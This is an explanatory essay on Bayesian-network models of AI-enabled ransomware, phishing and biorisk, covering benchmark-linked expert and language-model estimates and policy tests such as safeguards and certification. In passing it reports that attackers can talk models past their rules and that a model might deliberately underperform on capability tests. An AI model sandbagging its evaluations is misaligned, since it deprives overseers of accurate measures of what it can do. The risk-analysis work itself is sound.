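One of the nine networks covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its computers and demand money. Without AI, the researchers assume ten criminal groups of about ten people each, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million each time:

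10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

These figures draw on surveys by security companies, government reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each baseline network. To test whether such a reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

### How benchmark scores set the numbers

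To add AI to the network, the researchers put variables at the top for the hardest task an AI system can solve on each of two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Arrows run from these variables to the steps of the attack, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the loss.

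To work out what each score implies, the researchers asked experts to imagine that attackers have an AI and that a particular task is the hardest it can reliably solve, and to estimate each number in the network on that assumption. For the ransomware network, each expert estimated ten numbers at five levels of difficulty, giving a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made their estimates, discussed them in a session led by superforecasters, and then revised them.

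This was too slow to repeat for all nine networks. For the other eight, the researchers prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers also ran the language model on the ransomware network to compare its answers with the people's.

Some of the links between benchmarks and crime are weak. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, which is central to phishing (tricking people with fake messages). Murray and colleagues also doubt that the size of a ransom payment has much to do with either benchmark, but they needed an indicator for it and used Cybench.

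The last step combines the estimates by simulation. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the yearly loss. Many thousands of runs produce a spread of possible losses.

### What the nine networks found

The researchers calculated the risk with the best AI available in October 2025 and with an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The second case may now be more relevant, because AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025. The next table compares the estimated losses without AI and with the October 2025 AI.

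| Attack | Attacker | Estimated loss with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoice payments through phishing | Amateur | Higher (largest increase) |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Organised criminals | Higher |
| Ransomware, small or medium-sized firm | Organised criminals | Higher |
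| Ransomware, large firm | Organised criminals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Capable state | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major electricity company | Capable state | Higher |
| Spying on a weapons manufacturer | Leading state | Lower |

The paper's figures for ransomware against smaller firms give an idea of the size of the effect. The table below shows the most likely value of each factor, and the values in the two columns with AI are the language model's estimates. The bottom row multiplies the factors, as in the calculation without AI, and is a rough check rather than a result from the paper.

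| Ransomware, small or medium-sized firms | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Rough yearly loss | $100 million | $260 million | $590 million |

On this calculation, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the loss by about two and a half, mostly by making each attack more likely to succeed. The nine human experts estimated larger increases than the language model did at both levels of AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two sets of estimates were close for probabilities, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's figures were up to 70% lower.

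The simulated losses are also very uncertain. For the AI of October 2025, the most likely total is $103 million a year, but the middle 90% of the runs stretches from $9 million to $1.7 billion. For an AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely total is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. (The most likely total is lower than the product in the table because multiplying several uncertain numbers produces many small totals and a few enormous ones. For the same reason, it would be wrong to compare the $103 million with the $102 million for no AI and conclude that AI changes nothing.)

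A range this wide doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of AI is equally uncertain. If there were 20 ransomware groups instead of ten, both with and without AI, both losses would double and the ratio between them would stay the same. The charts in the paper don't separate uncertainty about the losses from uncertainty about AI's effect, because they divide the spread of losses with AI by a single average loss without it. To estimate how much a policy would change the risk, an analyst should use the same draws with and without the policy for everything it doesn't affect, then look at the spread of the differences.

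### Why AI appeared to reduce two of the risks

Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the two surprising falls in the table of attacks. The language model's written reasons suggest that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the language model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even when the best guess goes up.

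An invented example shows how. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution whose average is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is between 2 and 98 attackers, most likely 10. The average, which counts the most likely number four times, is (2 + 40 + 98) ÷ 6, or 23.3. The language model then estimates that AI would raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of 8 to 16. The new average is (8 + 48 + 16) ÷ 6, or 12. The number of attackers in the network therefore falls by about half, even though the language model estimated that AI would attract more of them.

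The same thing could easily spoil a policy test. If one team gives wide ranges for the risk without a rule, and another gives narrow ranges for the risk with it, the rule may seem to work even if nobody thinks it does. Asking the same people for both estimates would help, and so would asking them directly how much the rule changes each number.

### Which factors drive the increase

Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide each increase among the four factors. The order in which the factors change doesn't affect the result, because the factors multiply and the researchers worked with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the rough calculation for ransomware, the higher probability of success accounts for about three fifths of the increase with the AI of October 2025.

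The largest contributor varied across the nine attacks, but it was never the number of attempts. If the networks are right, a government would need different measures for different attacks, because prosecuting criminals mainly affects how many people attack, while security standards mainly affect whether they succeed.

The researchers included attacks on both small and large targets to see whether AI lets criminals move up to richer, better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For electricity companies, AI drew relatively more attackers towards large targets, but successful attacks on large targets rose less than those on small ones.

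However, each attack has its own network. If a rule improved security at large firms and criminals switched to small ones, the network for large firms would show the improvement, but the network for small firms would not change. Testing such a rule would require a variable for the attackers' choice of target, with arrows into both networks.

### Is "with AI or without it" a policy?

The comparison counts as an intervention because the benchmark variable has no parents. The experts also considered what would change if the attacker were given a better AI while the attacker, the victim and the victim's defences otherwise stayed as described.

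It is less clear what the intervention changes, because a benchmark score is only evidence of the ability that helps criminals rob companies. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse anything that looks like a problem from Cybench. The score would fall, and so would the network's estimate of ransomware profits, but criminals who found a way round the refusals would have the same help as before. To avoid this mistake, a modeller can add a variable for the AI's actual capability, with one arrow to the benchmark score and others to the steps of the attack, so that changing the score alone has no effect on crime in the model.

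This distinction matters for any law that is triggered by test results, because developers then have a reason to lower the score, as Volkswagen had with its emissions tests. Murray and colleagues also mention the danger that a model might deliberately perform badly in tests. They expect that, in larger sets of networks, this possibility could matter more than any other factor, because it would lower the estimates in all the networks.

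### Adding a safeguard to the ransomware network

Neither of the two papers tests a safeguard or a law. Murray and colleagues list estimating the effect of protective measures first among the uses of their method, and it is clear where such measures would fit in the networks. But the cyber networks assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do, either by getting round a company's restrictions or by using a model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers justify this by pointing out that people could still talk even the most advanced models into breaking their rules.

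They suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. It is important to multiply the right thing. Ransomware existed before AI, so a perfect safeguard would remove only the part of the loss that AI adds:

loss = loss without AI + P(access) × (loss with AI − loss without AI)

If safeguards let a quarter of the groups through, the rough figures of $100 million without AI and $260 million with it give a loss of 100 + 0.25 × 160, or $140 million. Multiplying the whole $260 million by 0.25 would give $65 million, as if restrictions on AI had also stopped about a third of the ransomware that needs no AI.

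Even the correct formula treats all groups as alike. The groups that get around the safeguards are probably the more skilled ones, which also carry out more successful attacks, so the true figure would be higher than $140 million. The result also depends on who adopts the safeguard, because P(access) stays close to 100% if one company restricts its model but criminals can download an equally capable one.

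A rule for victims would change a different part of the network. Suppose a government required smaller firms to keep backup copies of their data offline, and this halved the chance that encrypting a company's computers does serious damage. Because an attack needs that step to succeed, the network's estimate of the loss would also halve, from $260 million to $130 million. But this estimate assumes that an attack either succeeds completely or fails. A gang that can't do much damage by encrypting the computers can still threaten to publish the data it has stolen. If such an attack costs the victim half as much as a complete one, the loss falls only to $195 million. Murray and colleagues report that one well-known gang, Cl0p, increasingly relies on stealing data alone.

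The networks could also understate a rule's effect. They contain no arrow from the probability of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues say one might expect more people to try when success is more likely. If good backups made ransomware unprofitable, some gangs would give up, but the networks would not count that benefit.

The models also leave out defenders' use of AI, because the researchers think attackers are likely to adopt it faster. That assumption is plausible for the next year, the period the method is designed to forecast, but a government that wanted to subsidise AI tools for defenders would need a network that includes defenders' use of AI.

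### The Berkeley phishing example

The white paper by Jackson and colleagues approaches the same subject through the risk thresholds that AI companies have published. Many of these use words such as "meaningful" or "significant", so it is hard to tell when a model has crossed them. A few are numerical. One of the company Magic's thresholds, for example, is met if a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new security flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubled productivity on important hacking tasks but later dropped it.

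The wording of a threshold determines which variables the network needs. The SaferAI networks calculate probabilities and losses, so they can't directly show whether attacks have become ten times cheaper. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Rodriguez and colleagues that would suit Magic's threshold better, because it estimates how much AI reduces the cost of the most expensive steps in an attack. Murray and colleagues chose probabilities because costs combine money, time and knowledge, which are hard to express in one unit.

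Jackson and colleagues use the example of a threshold that an AI model crosses when it changes attackers' methods faster than defences can keep up, or suddenly shifts the threat landscape. They break this into smaller parts, including phishing. The phishing variables include how easily people can get hold of the AI, how sophisticated its messages are, and how well countermeasures work. A variable for the increase in phishing due to AI has four possible states, and its parents might include the availability of AI tools for attackers and the quality of phishing detection.

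Policies would act on specific variables in such a network. A rule on access to AI models would change the availability of tools, and a requirement for email providers would change detection. But nobody can directly observe the increase in phishing due to AI, which is also a variable in the network. Measuring it requires knowing how much phishing there would have been without AI, which the network is supposed to calculate. A variable for the total amount of phishing would be easier to use because email companies can count it, and the analyst can then calculate the effect of AI by changing the variable's parents.

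Jackson and colleagues present the example as an illustration of their approach. They call for more research on several parts of the approach, including how to combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion in one network. In the near term, they expect researchers to build small or medium-sized networks to answer narrow questions about a few of the most important thresholds. Starting small seems sensible, because a network for one kind of phishing and one rule for email providers would be far easier to check than one for AI cyber risk as a whole.

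### Forecasts of biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to testing particular policies in its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked superforecasters and specialists in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

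| Situation | Median expert estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards combine restrictions on AI models with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which suppliers check what customers are buying. If the figures are taken at face value, the safeguards reduce the risk by 1.1 percentage points, or 73%, which is almost all of the 1.2 points that AI adds.

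How the experts understood the questions determines whether their answers estimate effects. An expert told to suppose that AI matches virologists may also suppose that AI has advanced quickly in general, and that other dangerous tools have improved with it. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then include more than the effect of this one ability. The questions about safeguards have the same problem as forecasts that suppose a law has passed, because an expert may also imagine what led governments to require DNA screening.

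The comparison between 1.5% and 0.4% is easier to read as interventional, because the AI's ability is the same in both cases and the question names the measures. Most experts were probably estimating what the measures would do. A future survey could remove the doubt by asking directly about an intervention, and could also report the median of the experts' individual reductions, which needn't equal the difference between the two medians.

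Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti, who avoids some of this ambiguity by asking about a more specific change. One of Righetti's questions is how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. Such a question fits easily into a network because it specifies one variable and the size of the change.

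A network could also show the assumptions about safeguards behind the forecasts. With both safeguards in place, about a twelfth of the risk that AI adds remains (0.1 of 1.2 percentage points). If the model restrictions and the DNA screening were equally effective, worked independently and acted only on the added risk, each would have to stop about 71% of it, because 0.29 × 0.29 is roughly a twelfth. Each would have to be stronger if people skilled enough to get round an AI model's restrictions are also better at deceiving a DNA supplier, which may be the case. On the other hand, screening also stops people who don't use AI, so it would reduce part of the original 0.3%. An expert who answers 0.4% has to weigh all these factors at once, and another expert who disagrees can't tell from the answer which part to dispute.

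## How far can the results be trusted?

The calculations in a policy test are exact, but the most important input is often a guess. In the example network, certification lowers the risk by 73% because the certifier is assumed to stop 85% of unsafe releases, which is an invented figure. Someone modelling a real certification rule would have to estimate this figure before the rule exists. Renooij, who reviewed ways to obtain probabilities for Bayesian networks, points out that experts' knowledge and experience are often the only source. A modeller who can't recruit enough experts can borrow a figure from another regulated industry, take one from what experts have written, or ask a language model.

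### Asking experts

Murray and colleagues had their ransomware experts estimate, discuss and revise their figures under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For every number, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how likely the truth is to lie between the two limits. Stating limits guards against overconfidence. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* adds that the analyst combines the figures mathematically, so nobody has to give in to the most forceful person. This is a sensible precaution, since the same paper reports that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

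The protocol's record is encouraging, but it comes from other kinds of question. Its developers say in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions that it did well against prediction markets in early studies, and Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) applied it to natural resource management in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. A structured discussion can bring together what a group's members know, but it won't reveal how well a certifier would detect flaws in future AI systems if none of them knows.

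Another procedure, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests the experts first. They answer questions whose answers the analyst knows, and those who do better get more weight. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture about 18 of the true values, so an expert who captures only 10 is badly overconfident. Suppose one expert puts a probability at 10% and another at 40%. Equal weights give 25%, but if the first expert earned three times the weight of the second, the result is 17.5%. For AI risk, it is hard to find test questions close enough to the real one. An analyst can test experts on last year's ransomware attacks, but those who do well may not be good at judging a rule that nobody has tried.

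Suitable experts are also scarce. Murray and colleagues found few people who know both AI and the field at risk, and one network took up to a month of an expert's part-time work. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* recommends a large and diverse group of experts with as little personal stake in the answer as possible. Those two aims conflict for AI policy, because the people who know most about how developers decide on a release usually work for the developers.

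### Borrowing a figure from another industry

Meyer's figure of 80–90% for the effectiveness of certification came from unnamed regulations in other fields. An analyst could make a better analogy by naming the rule, explaining how its effect was measured, and listing how the other field differs from AI. The American aviation safety requirement, for example, is a target for designers, not a measure of the share of dangerous aircraft that certification keeps on the ground. Regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft years.

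Even a well-measured effect may not hold in another setting. When daycare centres in Israel began to fine parents for picking up their children late, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but came to see the fine as a price for being late. An estimate borrowed from a setting where fines work would have had the wrong sign. The earlier calculation of the penalty that would stop a developer from using uncertified systems has the same weakness, because it assumes that the developer felt no obligation that a small fine could displace.

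### Taking the numbers from a text

A modeller might extract probabilities from the large expert literature on AI risk. *AMTAIR* reports a small test of how consistently people do this. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer separately built networks from Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper on near-term AI as a contributor to existential risk. They drew nearly the same central variables and arrows, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on nuclear conflict if political decision-making is compromised. The paper often provides little basis for choosing a specific number. Readers could reasonably interpret the claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" as a probability of 0.4 or 0.7.

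Two readers and one paper make a weak test, and the readers' agreement on structure shows only that the text is clear, not that the arrows are right. The effect of a 30-point gap between readers depends on which probability they disagree about. If developers under pressure release 50% of their unsafe systems instead of 80%, the illustrative baseline risk falls from 3.25% to 2.28%, but certification still removes 69% of the risk, compared with 73%. If one reader puts the laboratory risk at 2% and another at 32%, the second will conclude that certification does harm.

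Meyer's software does the same job in under two minutes, compared with four to six hours for each human reader. It also stores an overall probability for every variable alongside the table that should imply it, and the two can disagree. In the Carlsmith excerpt, the stored probability of catastrophe is 0.05, but the tables imply about 0.20. Such a mismatch can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose that a policy halves the probability of disempowerment from 0.208 to 0.104. The risk of catastrophe calculated from the tables then falls from about 0.20 to 0.099, but an analyst who compares 0.099 with the stored 0.05 will report that the policy doubled the risk.

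The chapter's three-variable lawn example has a similar error. Its tables imply that the sprinkler runs with probability 0.322 and that the grass is wet with probability 0.453. The chapter lists 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for the grass, so somebody or something seems to have swapped them. The display code labels each variable with its stored total, which means that a user looking at the picture wouldn't notice. The safe practice is to calculate every total from the tables, starting with the variables that have no parents, both before and after the policy. (The 0.208 is itself a stored total, so even the 0.20 is only a partial check.)

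### Asking a language model

Before using a language model in place of security experts, Murray and colleagues checked its estimates of how much AI helps attackers. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could solve, and they moved in sensible directions when the attacker or the defender changed. Estimates based on two similar benchmarks stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and the model's trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show that the estimates are orderly, but the estimates could still be consistently too high or too low.

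In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested language models on 40 past policies whose effects researchers have measured, including the daycare fines. Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered each case ten times in each of five wordings, for a total of 8,000 answers.

In 14 of the 40 cases the models had to answer yes or no to a hypothesis, such as that a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment. In the other 26 they had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. They were right 79.6% of the time overall, 98.7% on the yes-or-no questions and 69.3% on the questions about direction, where random guessing would score 33%. The 98.7% means little, because the correct answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions is "no". Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine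 got between 63% and 65% of the 40 cases right.

The choice of model made a large difference on direction, from 51.7% for GPT-4.1 to 94.3% for GPT-5.2. The wording mattered even more.

| Wording of the question | Correct on direction |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% |
| The model is told that it is an experienced econometrician | 53.3% |
| The model reasons step by step | 93.1% |
| The model fills in a template of causes and confounding factors | 94.0% |
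| The question mentions analysts who think the policy had no effect | 34.2% |

Giving the model an expert's identity made its answers worse, which is a problem for anyone who simulates a panel of specialists. Murray and colleagues simulated such a panel, but they also made the model reason in stages, which helped in He's test. Taking the majority of ten answers to the same question raised the overall score only from 79.6% to 80.5%, so the models tended to repeat the same mistakes, which averaging more simulated experts wouldn't remove.

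He thinks the models struggle to override their first intuition. Step-by-step reasoning added 26.7 points on policies with obvious effects but only 13.8 on those with surprising ones. But many of the errors may come from misreading the question, which asks what would have happened if the policy had not existed. A model that overlooks the "not" will give the opposite answer. Where the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". The models also did no better on the obvious cases (68.2%) than on the surprising ones (69%), which is odd if intuition was the problem.

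The main limitation for a network is that the test covers only the direction of an effect. An analyst also needs to know its size, such as whether certification stops 50% or 85% of unsafe releases. The studies used in the test were also prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, and no such study exists for a rule that nobody has adopted.

### Two structures that fit the same data

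The network's arrows may also be wrong, and better numbers wouldn't fix that. *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions* notes that researchers often assume a network's structure or take it from experts. Data can expose some mistakes. The example network has no arrow from Pressure to Harm, so among unsafe systems that developers release, harm should be equally common with and without pressure. A difference between the two rates would mean that the network is missing an arrow.

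Other mistakes don't show up in the data, such as reversing the arrow between Pressure and Unsafe. A hidden common cause of the two can also go unnoticed. Suppose that half of all systems use a new technique that attracts many competitors and that nobody understands well, while the other half use an established one. Suppose also that Pressure itself has no effect on what developers build.

| Illustration | Share of systems | Probability of pressure | Probability of an unsafe system |
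|---|---|---|---|
| New technique | 50% | 90% | 38% |
| Established technique | 50% | 30% | 6% |

In this second network, the probability of pressure and an unsafe system together is:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.18

The example network gives the same figure (0.6 × 0.3). The overall probability of pressure is still 0.6, and that of an unsafe system is still 0.22. Because the tables for Deployed and Harm are also unchanged, every combination of the four original variables is exactly as likely as before, and the baseline is still 3.25%.

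Now suppose that a policy halves the probability of pressure, from 0.6 to 0.3. In the example network, fewer systems are unsafe and developers hold back more of those that are:

P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.093

P(Harm) = 0.093 × 0.2 + (0.16 − 0.093) × 0.02 = 0.0199

In the second network only the release decisions improve:

P(Unsafe and Deployed) = 0.22 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.099

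P(Harm) = 0.099 × 0.2 + (0.22 − 0.099) × 0.02 = 0.0222

The illustrative risk is therefore 1.99% or 2.22%, depending on the structure. The 2.22% figure holds if the remaining pressure falls on developers regardless of which technique they use. If the policy instead relieves a random half of the developers now under pressure, most of those still under pressure will be using the new technique, and the risk is 2.44%. In the example network, the risk is the same under either assumption.

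More records of the same four variables, collected without the policy in place, wouldn't show which network is right, but recording the technique would help. If the second network is right, systems built with the new technique will be unsafe 38% of the time, with or without pressure. It would also help to observe a change in pressure that had an unrelated cause, such as a rival going bankrupt over a bad property deal.

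The dispute doesn't change the result for every policy. Certification changes only the release decisions, and the two networks are the same before and after those decisions, so the illustrative risk under certification is 0.86% in both.

### One policy in several experts' models

This suggests that a practical way to deal with disagreement is to test the policy in each expert's model before trying to decide who is right. *AMTAIR* proposes doing so with models extracted from different authors. If a policy lowered the risk in Carlsmith's model but raised it in that of Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, the analyst would have found an assumption worth investigating. The chapter gives no results, but the example network can show how such a comparison works. Expert A accepts the original network. Expert B believes in the hidden common cause. Expert C accepts the original arrows but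 puts the risk from an unsafe system in the laboratory at 0.15 instead of 0.02.

| Risk of serious harm (illustration) | No policy | Certification | Pressure halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3.25% | 0.86% | 1.99% |
| Expert B | 3.25% | 0.86% | 2.22% |
| Expert C | 4.08% | 3.42% | 2.87% |

All three agree that either policy is better than none, so a government that could adopt only one wouldn't have to settle every dispute before acting. They disagree about which is better. The dispute between A and B doesn't affect that choice, which depends on whether one accepts C's view of laboratories. Averaging the last two columns gives 1.71% for certification and 2.36% for reducing pressure, which favours certification but doesn't show why the three disagree.

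Agreement across models is reassuring only if the experts reached their views separately. Three models built by people who read the same reports and talk to one another may share a mistake, so treating the models as independent would overstate the evidence.

### False precision

A figure such as 0.86% looks like a measurement, and critics object that exact probabilities for unprecedented events lend authority to speculation. *Discussion*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, replies that a modeller can use ranges and state the assumptions behind every result. It adds that people who call a catastrophe "highly likely" are already using probabilities, but vague ones. Murray and colleagues make the stronger point that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and yearly losses don't change, its builders have to explain the discrepancy. A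 forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

That defence works for ransomware, where losses occur every year, but much less well for a catastrophe that may happen once or never. Ranges can also be too narrow. Murray and colleagues say their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, so the method probably understates the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. A conclusion such as "certification removes more than half of the risk unless laboratories are much more dangerous than we think" would be more honest than a percentage with two decimal places.

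### Missing pathways and feedback

Every network leaves out some routes to harm. Modellers can allow for this with a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens for reasons outside the model. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they hadn't included every path to a successful attack.

Suppose that the example network omits a route that causes serious harm with probability 0.01, whatever the developer does. The illustrative risk without a policy is then:

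1 − (1 − 0.03248) × (1 − 0.01) = 4.22%

With certification, the risk is 1.85%. Certification still removes about 2.4 percentage points, but the relative reduction drops from 73% to 56%. Omitting a route that the policy doesn't affect therefore distorts the relative reduction much more than the absolute one. It is worse to omit a route that the policy opens, such as developers responding to certification by using unsafe systems internally.

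Adding detail to the model can make the problem worse. An expert who estimates a whole step of an attack may allow for methods that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues warn that once the modeller splits the step into parts, only the listed methods count. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate the parts, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen.

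Bayesian networks don't allow loops, so feedback is harder to represent, as when accidents lead to stricter rules, which then reduce accidents. Modellers can avoid loops by including a copy of each variable for every year, but they then have to estimate how strongly each year affects the next, and small errors in those estimates can build up. *Discussion* suggests using other tools alongside the network, such as simulations of many interacting companies. It also claims that early results show formal models outperforming intuition on complex risks, but doesn't say which results. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that formal models make omissions easier to spot. A critic can notice that a diagram has no arrow for public reaction more easily than that a minister has forgotten about it.

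### Errors that go together

A network can have the right arrows and still give a misleading answer if its numbers are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose that an attack has three steps, and that each step works with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.8. Both values are equally plausible, so the average is 0.6. (These numbers are invented.) If the three errors are unrelated, the expected chance of success is 0.6³, or 21.6%. But the experts may have misjudged how capable the AI is, in which case all three steps are at 0.4 or all three at 0.8:

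(0.4³ + 0.8³) ÷ 2 = 28.8%

The expected risk is a third higher, and the chance of the worst case, in which more than half of attacks succeed, rises from one in eight to one in two.

A modeller who can name the shared cause can add it as a parent of all three steps. *Discussion* gives the example of a research culture that affects both progress in AI and spending on safety. If nobody can name the cause, the modeller can use a copula, a statistical device that leaves each probability unchanged and specifies how strongly they move together. Murray and colleagues left copulas out for simplicity, although using one expert's numbers throughout a simulation run preserves some of the connection. If the strength of the connection is also unknown, the modeller can calculate the result once with unrelated errors and once with fully shared errors, and report both.

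### People who can't read the model

The last objection is that relying on these networks can leave people without a say. Perkins, Tai and Marsh, in *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, observe that the knowledge and assumptions behind most networks are often clear only to their developers. A legislator who can't read a probability table has to take the result on trust, as does the public.

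*Discussion* replies that good software can show the same model at several levels, with plain descriptions for people who don't want the mathematics and controls that let them change an assumption. That helps, but people participate only in a limited way if they can change the numbers but somebody else has already chosen the variables. Perkins and colleagues go further and propose that the network's developers set out, next to the network, the evidence for and against each part and the relevant factors they left out. A nurse or a lawyer could then object to an omission without understanding the calculations.

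Some of the decisions aren't technical. Jackson and colleagues call the definition of intolerable risk a societal question, and they point out that the people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly don't control the technology. In the example network, someone had to decide what counts as serious harm and whether to count the benefits of safe systems, and people can have good opinions about both without reading the network's tables.

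### Testing a model of something that has never happened

In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) ask how to validate a network that rests entirely on expert judgement when no data exist to compare it with. They borrow from psychology, where researchers have to validate measures of things like intelligence that nobody can observe directly. Jackson and colleagues adapt five of the framework's seven tests to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

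| Test of validity | Question for the network |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Do its variables and arrows agree with established accounts of how attacks work? |
| Face | Do specialists think that it measures what it should? |
| Content | Does it cover the whole subject, or does it omit something like social engineering? |
| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures of risk, such as exercises in which experts attack a system? |
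| Predictive | Given the earlier data, would it have predicted new incidents? |

A network that fails any of these tests needs work. Passing them is weaker evidence that the network is right, especially about policies. The networks with and without the hidden common cause would do equally well on the concurrent and predictive tests, as long as the tests used only the original four variables and no policy changed the pressure. The predictive test is also very slow for rare harms. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% in one model and 1% in another, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% in the first and 90% in the second, so observing ten such years would favour the first only slightly.

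Experiments on single arrows are faster. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before "uplift studies", in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Such a study deliberately changes one variable, as a policy would, so it tests the causal effect that the arrow represents. They think the records of companies that monitor cyberattacks could also provide a check. One of their models predicts a clearly visible rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. But AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly, so a rise at the predicted time could have another cause.

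Jackson and colleagues point to ecology, shipping and the chemical industry as fields where analysts have used Bayesian networks despite having little data. Long use in a field shows that people find the networks helpful, but not that the networks predicted a policy's effects correctly. Checking that requires recording the prediction before the policy starts and comparing it with a careful estimate of what the policy did.

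Modellers could practise on the 40 past policies in Yanjie He's collection. Without knowing a policy's outcome, they would receive only what people knew before it took effect, build a network, and predict the direction and size of the effect. Policies such as daycare fines are very different from frontier AI policies, but modellers who often predicted the wrong direction for them would have little reason to trust their estimate for certification.
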